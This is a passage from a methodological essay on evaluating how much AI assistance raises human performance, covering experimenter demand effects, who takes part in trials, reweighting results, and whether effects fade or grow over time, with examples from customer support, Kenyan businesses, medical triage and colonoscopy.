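One explanation is that the participants weren't paying attention. Only about a third of those who had been told nothing could pick out the hypothesis from a list, and in the first survey, telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. The researcher Gaurav Sood favours this explanation, according to *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog. If he is right, participants are more likely to change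 their behaviour in uplift studies than in surveys, because they may spend hours on a task under supervision and so pay more attention. De Quidt and colleagues did find that attentive people in a nationally representative panel responded more to the hints.

Inattention can't fully explain this, though. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) studied 2,254 people. Participants who read about the hypothesis changed their beliefs about what the researchers expected, so they had evidently understood it, but they didn't change their behaviour. One task was sharing money with a stranger, for which de Quidt and colleagues had found a gap of 0.24 standard deviations with weak hints.

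*The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) describes a stress test that mimicked a dishonest experimenter by asking one arm to aim high and the other to aim low. The researchers used the strong "favour" wording on students from a university laboratory's participant pool and on two online groups. One finding they tried to eliminate was that people overpay for long shots and underpay for near-certain wins. Students asked to bid low still offered $0.74 more than a long shot was worth on average, and students asked to bid high still offered $2.89 less than a near-certain win was worth. None of the expected differences vanished or reversed. But in the larger online samples, strong demand created a difference where there should have been none.

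*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. This guards against chance findings but not demand effects, because a consistent bias passes any threshold if the sample is big enough. A small positive uplift from a very large sample is therefore more suspect than a large uplift.

De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects, and that their impact is probably limited. That seems fair for short online tasks. But participants in all the demand experiments above read or listened to standard instructions online, and Mummolo and Peterson note that theorists consider automated experiments the least likely setting for demand effects. Participants in a laboratory study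 who see the same staff for weeks have many more cues about what the researchers expect, and more reason to want to please them.

### Putting bounds on the true effect

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects, because being given the AI is itself a cue. Suppose that an AI arm would score 65 and a control arm 57 if nobody cared what the researchers wanted, so the true effect is 8 points. The AI arm tries a little harder to oblige them and scores 66, while the control arm eases off and scores 56. The study reports 10 points:

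$$\underbrace{66-56}_{\text{measured}} = \underbrace{(65-57)}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{(66-65)}_{\text{demand, AI arm}} - \underbrace{(56-57)}_{\text{demand, control arm}}$$

If demand had added one point to both arms, the bias would have cancelled out. Researchers can't see the 65 or the 57, but the method developed by de Quidt and colleagues puts limits on them:

1. Randomly split each arm in half.
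2. Tell one half of each arm that you expect people with these instructions to score higher than they normally would, and tell the other half that you expect them to score lower.
3. Calculate the average score in each of the four groups. In this example, the AI arm scores 68 with the "higher" hint and 62 with the "lower" one, and the control arm scores 59 and 55.
4. For the smallest possible effect, subtract the control arm's high score from the AI arm's low score. For the largest, subtract the control arm's low score from the AI arm's high score.

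The true effect then lies between 3 and 13 points:

$$62 - 59 = 3 \qquad\qquad 68 - 55 = 13$$

Since the range excludes zero, demand alone can't explain the AI's benefit. If the hints had moved the AI arm between 58 and 68 and the control arm between 55 and 61, the range would have been −3 to 13, and the AI might have been useless or slightly harmful.

De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to the key-pressing task, to find out how much a small bonus increases effort. These are the average scores in ten minutes, rounded to the nearest ten, with the strong hints:

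| | Asked to work less | No hint | Asked to work more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,020 | 1,360 | 1,620 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 1,800 | 1,900 | 1,970 |

Without hints, the bonus adds about 540 points. The strong hints give a wide range for this effect, from about 180 to 950 points, but even the low end is well above zero. The weak hints, which the researchers consider sufficient for most studies, narrow the range to between 530 and 588.

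The method depends on three assumptions. First, people must on average move in the direction of the hint, which they generally do. Second, the hint must be stronger than the cues already present in the study, or it won't push people far enough to bracket their natural behaviour. Researchers can't check this directly, because they never observe behaviour without any such cues. Third, the hint must change only what participants think the researchers want.

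That last assumption may not hold in an uplift study. Telling participants in the AI arm that you expect high scores also suggests that the AI is good, which may raise their own expectations of it. The range would then reflect expectancy effects as well as demand effects. It may also be lopsided, because participants can do badly on request but can't solve problems beyond their ability.

The range of 3 to 13 also leaves out sampling error, which grows as the groups get smaller. In a study with 110 participants, each of the four groups would have only 27 or 28 people. De Quidt and colleagues got similar results more cheaply by having people do the task again at the end, this time with a hint. That works when the task is sharing money, but a novice who has just spent a day on a biology problem can't come to it fresh a second time.

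A simpler option is to give both arms the same hint. If both hear that the researchers expect high scores, the measured effect in the example is 68 − 59 = 9, closer to the true 8 than the original 10. Averaging this with the result when both arms hear the opposite (62 − 55 = 7) gives 8, although real data would not match the true effect so exactly.

### Ratings, effort and pay in AI studies

None of these demand experiments gave participants an AI, so applying their results to uplift studies is partly guesswork. The sham-AI experiments come closer, but they varied what participants believed about the tool, not what they thought the researchers wanted. Demand effects may still help explain why self-ratings moved more than scores, if participants who had just heard about a performance-enhancing AI gave favourable ratings out of politeness.

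Demand effects should influence self-ratings more than measured output, because participants can easily move a slider from 5 to 6, but they need knowledge to find the fault in a failed procedure. The question "How much did the AI help you?" also makes the purpose of the study obvious. In a trial by the research organisation METR, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and demand effects are one of several possible reasons. However, Mummolo and Peterson found no demand effect without a bonus, even though most of their outcomes were stated opinions and preferences, which are also easy to change.

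Timed or independently scored work can also be affected, because participants can choose how hard to try. In the key-pressing task, the strong hints changed unpaid scores by about 600 points but paid scores by only about 170, or 0.78 and 0.23 standard deviations. A bonus for good work therefore seems to reduce how much participants change their effort to please the researchers. Real stakes may not have the same effect on decisions that don't depend on effort. De Quidt and colleagues compared real with hypothetical stakes in choices about giving, investing and saving, and participants responded to the hints about equally in both.

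Pay can also change the uplift. With a flat fee, control participants may stop early, while the AI arm gets most of its marks with little effort. A bonus for correct answers could shrink the gap by getting control participants to try harder, or widen it by getting the AI arm to check the chatbot's answers. Hourly pay gives participants no reason to finish early, so it can hide time savings. A prize for the best overall score may demoralise control participants who think they can't win. Using the same pay rule in both arms keeps the comparison fair, but the rule should also resemble the incentives of the people the study is about.

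Demand effects, like expectancy effects, are sometimes worth keeping. De Quidt and colleagues point out that an experimenter may stand in for a real authority, such as a manager who is keen on AI, and that participants' wish to please the experimenter is then part of the effect of interest.

When volunteers play attackers, it is hard to predict whether being studied will make them try harder or hold back. They may think that an AI company running the study hopes to find its model harmless, or that a safety organisation hopes to find the model dangerous. Some may hold back because success feels wrong, or because they know that researchers will read their chats. Others may work through tedious steps for hours because, as Orne found, people will do almost anything once they have agreed to be in an experiment.

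Researchers can at least ask participants afterwards what result they thought the study was meant to produce. Orne warned that this often fails because participants fear that knowing too much will spoil their data, and researchers would rather not find out how much participants knew. Participants have less reason to pretend they didn't know if the question is open-ended and researchers promise not to exclude anyone for their answer.

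## How much does the result depend on who takes part?

A study can give a misleading result if its participants differ from the people who will use the AI, even if they behave as they would at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to define the users they want to generalise to, including whether they are novices or experts and whether they are new to AI. Domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, is separate from AI skill, which is knowing how to get good work from an AI. For example, a professor of virology may never have used a chatbot.

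Expertise has opposing effects on uplift. Experts ask better questions and catch more of the AI's errors, but they also solve more problems unaided, which leaves the AI less to add. Skill at using AI mostly increases uplift, because it helps people little when they work without AI.

A simple model makes this concrete. Each participant answers one question, and four probabilities determine how much the AI helps:

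- $p$: the person answers correctly without AI
- $q$: the AI gives this person a correct answer, which depends on how they ask
- $a$: the person accepts a correct answer that they wouldn't have found alone
- $m$: the person abandons their own correct answer when the AI's answer is wrong

If the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not the person is, the uplift is

$$(1-p)\,q\,a \;-\; p\,(1-q)\,m$$

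The left-hand term is the share of wrong answers that the AI corrects, and the right-hand term is the share of correct answers that it spoils. With invented numbers:

| | $p$ | $q$ | $a$ | $m$ | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, not skilled with AI | 20% | 60% | 50% | 50% | +20 points |
| Novice, skilled with AI | 20% | 80% | 70% | 50% | +43 points |
| Expert | 80% | 80% | 70% | 10% | +10 points |
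| Expert who trusts the AI too much | 80% | 80% | 70% | 80% | −2 points |

The careful expert gets better advice than the unskilled novice and ignores most of the bad advice, but gains only half as much because the expert has few mistakes left to correct. Skill in using AI more than doubles the novice's gain, even though the novice knows no more about the subject.

But experts can also gain more than novices. Suppose a problem is so hard that, without AI, experts solve it 20% of the time and novices never do. If the careful expert's other numbers stay the same, the expert gains 44 percentage points. A novice who gets a correct answer from the AI only 20% of the time, and accepts it half the time, gains 10. So whether AI seems to help weak or strong participants more depends partly on how hard the task is.

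### Who gains at work?

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small businesses. In late 2020 and early 2021, their employer gave many of them an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested replies.

Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so the study was not a randomised trial. The agents they chose were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got the assistant. To account for this, the researchers compared each agent's results before and after getting the assistant, and used agents without it to subtract changes that affected everyone. This lowered the estimated gain from 24% to 15%. The employer had earlier run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar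 results. However, the researchers could not tell which agents were in the pilot's control group, so they had to compare the AI users with all the other agents.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment at the online retailer Alibaba. In January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 customer-service agents an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, while 3,045 others worked without it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year.

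Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 small-business owners in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. They surveyed the owners about revenue and profit seven times between May and November 2023, three times before assignment and four times after.

| Study | Average effect | Weakest participants | Strongest participants |
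|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2020–21 | 15% more problems resolved per hour | 36% more (bottom fifth) | No clear change in speed, slightly lower quality (top fifth) |
| Ni and colleagues, 2024 | Customer rating up 0.04 on a five-point scale | Up 0.81 (bottom fifth) | Down 0.28 (top fifth) |
| Otis and colleagues, 2023 | No clear change in revenue and profit | About 8% worse (bottom half) | About 15% better, but possibly no change (top half) |

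The customer-support results fit the idea that AI helps weaker workers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated skill from experience, and found that agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour with the assistant, while those with over a year in the job gained nothing. When training the assistant, its developer gave extra weight to the best agents' conversations, so the suggestions may have passed on those agents' methods to everyone else. The best agents already used these methods, so they had little to learn from the suggestions, which may have distracted them.

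Ni and colleagues found signs that the assistant distracted the top fifth of agents. When these agents used it, they spent more time in other customers' chats, replied more slowly, and had more customers come back within ten minutes. They used it in 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth.

But some of the pattern in the Alibaba ratings may be regression to the mean. An agent's average rating over four weeks depends partly on luck, so the bottom fifth includes many agents who just had a bad month and would improve anyway, while many in the top fifth would decline. Comparing agents with and without AI in the same fifth avoids this problem because both groups drift the same way. But the regression that Ni and colleagues describe adjusts for daily changes shared by all agents. Unless it also allows each fifth its own trend, it will attribute some of that drift to the AI. There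 is some reason to suspect this, because the five effects average about 0.16, four times the overall estimate, if we count the fourth fifth's statistically insignificant effect as zero. Differences in how many rated chats each fifth handled might explain part of the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the same problem and found that productivity rose at every skill level after the assistant was introduced, including the top level, where regression to the mean would have lowered it.

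Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to GPT-4 in 2023. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 improved answers on some consulting tasks, with less skilled consultants again accounting for most of the improvement, but it could make performance worse on tasks beyond its abilities. This may be because, as in the model above, the AI corrects few mistakes and spoils more correct answers when $q$ is low, so people who would have been right without it have the most to lose.

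### Why did the stronger businesses gain in Kenya?

The Kenyan result goes in the opposite direction. The difference between the two halves of the sample was 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.48), and it is reasonably well supported because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and the interval excludes zero. The gain among stronger businesses is less certain, since its interval, −0.02 to 0.38, includes zero.

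Otis and colleagues changed their explanation between versions. In February 2024 they suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems, such as looming bankruptcy. In a later version, they found no such difference in the questions or in the adviser's answers, but found that the owners had acted on different parts of the advice. Struggling owners tended to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise, while successful ones found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. The published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, keeps this second explanation. Both explanations came from exploring the data afterwards, so even the second deserves some caution.

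If this explanation is right, the Kenyan and customer-support results are compatible. A support agent can send a decent suggestion with one click. The average Kenyan business owner received nearly two dozen suggestions of mixed quality and had to decide which to try, often at their own expense. AI may therefore help weaker workers most when they can use its output directly, and stronger workers most when the hard part is choosing which suggestions to follow.

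Random assignment of the adviser doesn't establish why groups respond differently, because the researchers didn't randomise the owners' own characteristics. Owners with higher profits may have better judgement, but they may also have more cash to act on advice.

About a third of the owners already used ChatGPT every week, and Otis and colleagues also found no clear difference between the adviser's effect on them and on the other owners (p = 0.52). This is weak evidence that AI skill doesn't matter, because people can use a chatbot every week without using it well.

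### What gets lost between the model and the user?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* shows that a capable model can serve ordinary users badly. In this trial, run between August and October 2024, members of the British public read descriptions of symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

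When the researchers gave the full descriptions to the three models directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control arm's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while participants did so about 43% of the time whether or not they had a model.

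Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases when talking with users, compared with 95% when given the full description. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

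Even more was lost after the model had given a correct suggestion, as the figure fell from 69% to below 35%. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users then listed in their answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better. In terms of the model above, $q$ was lower than the models' solo scores implied, and users were poor at recognising correct answers.

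Testing a model without users measures how well it performs when the question is complete and nobody can misread the answer. The results may not even show which model will serve users best. Without users, Llama 3 did best, naming a relevant condition 99% of the time, and Command R+ did worst, at 91%. In conversation with users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% for Llama 3, although the margins of error overlap.

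Replacing the users with another AI didn't solve the problem. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patients, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients also found different scenarios easy than people did. Their choices were too consistent, with the right level of care chosen either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

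The gap between a model's performance and that of its users probably depends on who the users are. The rheumatology students described earlier more than doubled their rate of correct diagnoses with a language model, possibly because medical students know which symptoms to mention. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive. Participants in the medical trial were also paid £2.25 to act out symptoms they had read about. Someone who is actually ill may describe the pain more fully, or be too worried to read the reply carefully. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, but the user would still have to decide which suggestion to believe.

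### Carrying a result over to other people

If researchers know how the effect differs between groups, they can adjust a study's result to fit another population:

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \sum_g w_g\,\tau_g$$

Here $\tau_g$ is the effect in group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's share of real users. Suppose that AI raises scores by 20 points among people who are skilled with AI and by 4 points among everyone else. Keen volunteers make up most of the study, so 80% of its participants are skilled, compared with 25% of real users:

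$$\text{study: } 0.8\times 20 + 0.2\times 4 = 16.8 \qquad\qquad \text{real users: } 0.25\times 20 + 0.75\times 4 = 8$$

The study's average is about twice what real users would gain, even though both of its group estimates are right.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it gives the most weight to the group with the fewest participants. If the study has 110 participants and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the original estimate runs from about 9 to 24. The interval for the reweighted estimate is wider, from about −5 to 21, because three-quarters of the weight falls on the 22 unskilled participants. If the study had no unskilled participants, the formula could not produce an estimate.

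The formula also assumes that, within each group, participants gain as much as real users do. This fails if the groups leave out a trait that matters. Suppose that the effect also depends on whether people check the AI's answers, which nobody recorded:

| | Checks the answers | Doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Skilled with AI** | +26 | +2 |
| **Not skilled with AI** | +6 | −2 |

Three-quarters of the volunteers check, in both skill groups, which produces the averages of 20 and 4 that the study found. Only a quarter of real users check, so skilled users gain 8 points on average (0.25 × 26 + 0.75 × 2) and unskilled users gain nothing (0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 2). The true effect among real users is

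$$0.25\times 8 + 0.75\times 0 = 2$$

The reweighted estimate of 8 is four times too high, and nothing in the study's data would reveal the error. Recruiting more participants in the same way would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

This could easily have happened in the Kenyan study. If Otis and colleagues had recorded only ChatGPT use, they would have found little difference between groups and might have assumed that the average applied everywhere. Their data on business performance show that the predicted effect depends heavily on the target population. If 80% of owners resembled the weaker half of the sample and the rest resembled the stronger half, the average effect would be about −0.03 standard deviations (0.8 × −0.09 + 0.2 × 0.19), compared with 0.05 in the study. That estimate is far too imprecise to show harm, but it is much less promising than the study's average.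 The sample was also unusual because the researchers recruited owners through Facebook advertisements and kept only those who completed three surveys, and the median participant was 26 with a college degree.

Nobody knows what share of would-be attackers are novices, so any single average effect for misuse depends on a guess about that share. Reporting each group's effect separately is more useful, which is one reason to run trials with PhD-level biologists as well as novices.

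### Can researchers fix the sample?

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested screening participants for AI skill, considering skill when assigning them, training them beforehand and adjusting for skill in the analysis. These remedies solve different problems, and some make a sample less like real users.

Screening makes participants more alike, which reduces noise and helps a small study detect an effect. But a study that admits only skilled AI users estimates the effect only for that group. That estimate suits a developer who wants to know what a capable person could do with a model, but not a hospital whose staff have mostly never used one.

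In stratified assignment, researchers sort participants by a characteristic such as skill before the study, then randomise separately within each group. Otis and colleagues stratified by gender and business performance. Paskov and colleagues warn that uneven AI skill can confound the comparison between arms. With proper random assignment, any imbalance is due to chance, and stratifying removes most of it. Stratifying doesn't change who volunteered or make a small study big enough to compare effects between groups. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves, the difference between the halves' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people.

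Training participants changes what a study measures. The support agents in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study had a three-hour online session before they got the assistant, while the Kenyan owners had a five-minute introduction. A result obtained after three hours of training applies to people who will get similar training, and most people who open a chatbot get none. Training also tends to teach the habits that separate good users from bad ones, such as supplying the full context and checking the answer, so it may remove failures that would limit uplift in practice. However, results from trained participants may better predict what people will achieve once they have had time to learn.

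Researchers can measure both how much AI helps untrained users and how much training adds by randomising the training. One arm works without AI, another gets the AI with no instruction and a third gets the AI after a lesson in using it. If their average scores are 50, 58 and 65, untrained users gain 8 points and training adds 7. This design also gives much better evidence that AI skill matters than comparing people who already differ in skill. Skilled users may also be younger, keener or better educated. The lesson should cover the AI and not the task, since otherwise trained participants would also know more about the subject. The drawback is that a third arm leaves fewer people in each.

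Measuring participants' skill with AI takes little effort, and results can't be reweighted by skill without it. Asking how often people use AI is probably not enough. A short practice task with a chatbot, scored before assignment, would be better, although it would also give the control arm practice with AI and remind them of what they are missing. Measures taken afterwards are harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents who followed an AI assistant's suggestions most closely in their first month gained about 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. However, they note that agents may follow suggestions more because they have more to gain from them. Any measure of AI skill will also go out of date quickly, because someone who was unusually good with a chatbot in 2023 may be an average user now.

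## Does the effect of AI help fade or grow with time?

Many uplift experiments consist of a single session, but people who adopt an AI may use it for years. Even a study with the right participants can mislead if the effect is still changing when the study ends. At least four processes can change it:

| Process | What happens | A short study's estimate, compared with the long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
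| Novelty wears off | People stop giving the tool extra attention and effort | Too high |
| Users learn | They ask better questions and learn which answers to distrust | Too low |
| Unaided skill changes | People practise less without the AI, or learn from it | Too high or too low, depending on the comparison group |
| The AI changes | The provider improves it, or makes it refuse more requests | Too high or too low |

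### The novelty argument

The worry about novelty comes from research on teaching. In *Reconsidering Research on Learning from Media* (1983), the educational psychologist Richard Clark argued that television and computers deliver teaching but don't cause learning, much as a grocery truck doesn't improve anyone's diet. When students did learn more from a new medium, Clark thought one reason was that they paid more attention and tried harder while it was unfamiliar, and that the gains shrank as they got used to it.

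Clark's main evidence was a meta-analysis of computer-based teaching in secondary schools, which James Kulik, Robert Bangert and George Williams published the same year. The average advantage over ordinary teaching was smaller in longer studies:

| Length of study | Average advantage (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 weeks | 0.56 |
| 5 to 8 weeks | 0.30 |
| More than 8 weeks | 0.20 |

An advantage of 0.56 would move an average student to about the 71st percentile, while 0.20 would move them only to the 58th. But the table compares different studies rather than following the same students over time. Short studies may also have had closer supervision, or tests that matched the computer lessons more closely, and either could produce the same pattern without any novelty effect. The pattern also didn't appear everywhere. *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik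 and Cohen, 1980) combined 59 evaluations and found a small benefit, and Clark acknowledged that novelty didn't seem to explain it.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* made a similar comparison for generative AI and found no significant difference between shorter and longer studies. This is mildly reassuring, but it has the same weakness as Clark's evidence, because studies of different lengths also differ in other ways.

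Companies that test changes to their websites have a more direct method. They show the change to a random subset of users and plot the difference in outcomes between the two groups against the number of days since each user entered the experiment. A line that starts high and falls to a steady level suggests a novelty effect, and a rising line suggests learning. Plotting against the calendar date would blur the pattern, because each date mixes new users with those who joined earlier. The same people should also appear at every point on the line, because if users who dislike the change stop visiting, the line can rise even though nobody is benefiting more than before.

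*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) applied a simple version of this to exercise. For a month, one group used AI self-modelling, a technique that encourages people by letting them see themselves perform well. The researchers compared the group's advantage over a control group in days 1–7 and days 22–28. For wall-sits, the advantage rose from about 18 to 31 on the study's performance measure, and for crunches from about 15 to 28. The benefit hadn't vanished by the fourth week, but whether it had grown is much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the change in wall-sits runs from about −17 to 43.

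People's opinions of a tool can also worsen over time. In the 2025 wet-lab trial, novices' confidence in AI fell between weeks 2 and 8. But in the sham-AI experiments, beliefs about a tool changed a lot while scores barely changed, so worsening opinions are weak evidence that uplift is falling.

### Two accurate studies that disagree

A simple model shows how novelty and learning combine. Suppose that the effect of an AI after $t$ weeks of use is

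$$\tau(t) = L + N\cdot 2^{-t/2} + G\,\bigl(1-2^{-t/8}\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the part of the effect that is there from the start and lasts. $N$ is the size of the novelty bonus on the first day, and the bonus halves every two weeks. $G$ is the most that users can gain by learning to use the tool, and they get half of that gain in the first eight weeks.

Imagine an assistant for insurance clerks, whose work assessors mark out of 100. Let $L$ be 2 points, $N$ be 10 and $G$ be 4:

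| Weeks of use | Lasting effect | Novelty | Learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 26 | 2 | 0 | 3.6 | 5.6 |

The average gain would be 9.5 points in a two-week study and 5.5 in a six-month study. If the licences are worth buying only for a gain of at least 7 points, the insurer would buy them based on the first study but not the second. The results could differ this way even if neither study had any flaws, because the studies measure the effect over different periods.

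A longer study can also give a larger estimate. If the novelty bonus were 1 point and the potential gain from learning were 10, the average effect would be 3.5 points in the two-week study and 8.1 in the six-month study. The effect at the end of six months would be 10.9, so the longer study's average would still understate what experienced users gain. An insurer that plans to keep the assistant for years should ask for the result in the final weeks as well as the average.

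Separating these processes takes more than a measurement at the start and another at the end. In the first example, the clerks get better at using the assistant throughout, but those two measurements show only a fall in the effect from 12 to 5.6. The dip and the recovery show up only with the measurement at week 8. People may also learn the job itself, as the customer-support agents may have done by picking up the best agents' methods from an assistant's suggestions. They would keep some of that gain if the employer took the assistant away.

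### What people can do once the AI is gone

The model above leaves out what happens to people's unaided skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied this in nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes the procedure. In autumn 2023, students in grades nine to eleven completed four sessions, each on a different mathematics topic. In each session, teachers reviewed the topic, students practised it for 90 minutes, and then the students took a test of what they had learned, without AI. Each classroom was randomly assigned to practise with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a GPT-4 tutor with instructions designed to protect learning, or neither.

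During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the unaided tests, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this loss. A study that graded only the practice problems would have reported a large benefit from both tools.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. These students were still learning the material, so they mostly missed the benefit of practice rather than losing a skill, as an expert might. That could matter just as much in the long run. A person who never learns to solve a problem is also less able to notice when the AI solves it wrongly, so poor unaided skill could eventually reduce performance with the AI too.

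Other experiments have found no such harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. However, students chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may already have been more interested in the topic.

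*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no evidence that using AI on one task harmed performance on a follow-up exercise without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. Its researchers avoid calling this learning, because the exercise came immediately after the task and didn't require the same skills. A delay of minutes or a week is too short to show what years of relying on an AI would do.

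### When the comparison gets weaker

Loss of skill can make an AI look more useful than it is. Suppose workers score 60 without AI and 70 with it. After months of using the AI, they still score 70 with it but only 54 without it. Comparing them with colleagues who never had the AI gives an uplift of 10 points. Having the same workers alternate between the two conditions gives 16, because they have become 6 points worse at working without the AI.

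The employer gained 10 points by introducing the AI and would lose 16 on a day when the system failed. Both figures can be useful, but it would be a mistake to report the 16 points as the benefit of introducing the AI.

This may have happened in colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021. The AI then switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared roughly three months before AI was introduced with three months after, leaving out each clinic's first 100 procedures with AI available.

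| Period | AI during the procedure | Procedures that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI arrived | No | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

AI seems to have raised detection by about 3 percentage points relative to unaided procedures in the same period, but detection with AI was still about 3 points lower than before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the 6-point fall in unaided detection is (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that whatever caused this fall may also have inflated the benefit of AI in randomised trials, which found an average increase of 8.1 points.

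They propose that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when it is off. That seems more plausible than a loss of ability, since these doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience and the fall took only three months. An eye-tracking experiment they cite also found that endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI helped them.

But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The fall was also uneven, with detection dropping by 15.1 points among the five female endoscopists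 and by only 2.9 among the 14 men, whose result was compatible with no change. The two clinics with the highest starting rates fell the most, which the researchers say may be regression to the mean.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the change could be a reallocation of skill. Doctors with a reliable polyp detector might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a polyp. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. The Polish researchers reply that their study generates hypotheses and can't settle the matter.

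Later evidence gives less reason for alarm. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of procedures that found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
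|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but that estimate is uncertain enough for the two results to be compatible.

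The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret. On average, their procedures in the last phase came 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another reason for the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If doctors lose the habit of relying on AI once they stop using it, both findings could be right. In that case, the habit would be most concerning in uplift studies where participants alternate between working with AI and without it.

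### How long have effects lasted?

The longest-running evidence also comes from endoscopy. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 patients from 2021 to 2023 at a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection improved over time in the rooms with AI and didn't decline in the rooms without it. This suggests that AI help can last for years, but doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and the researchers did not randomise the rooms. A polyp detector is also a narrow tool that gives its user little to learn, so a chatbot's benefit might fade or grow even where a polyp detector's would not.

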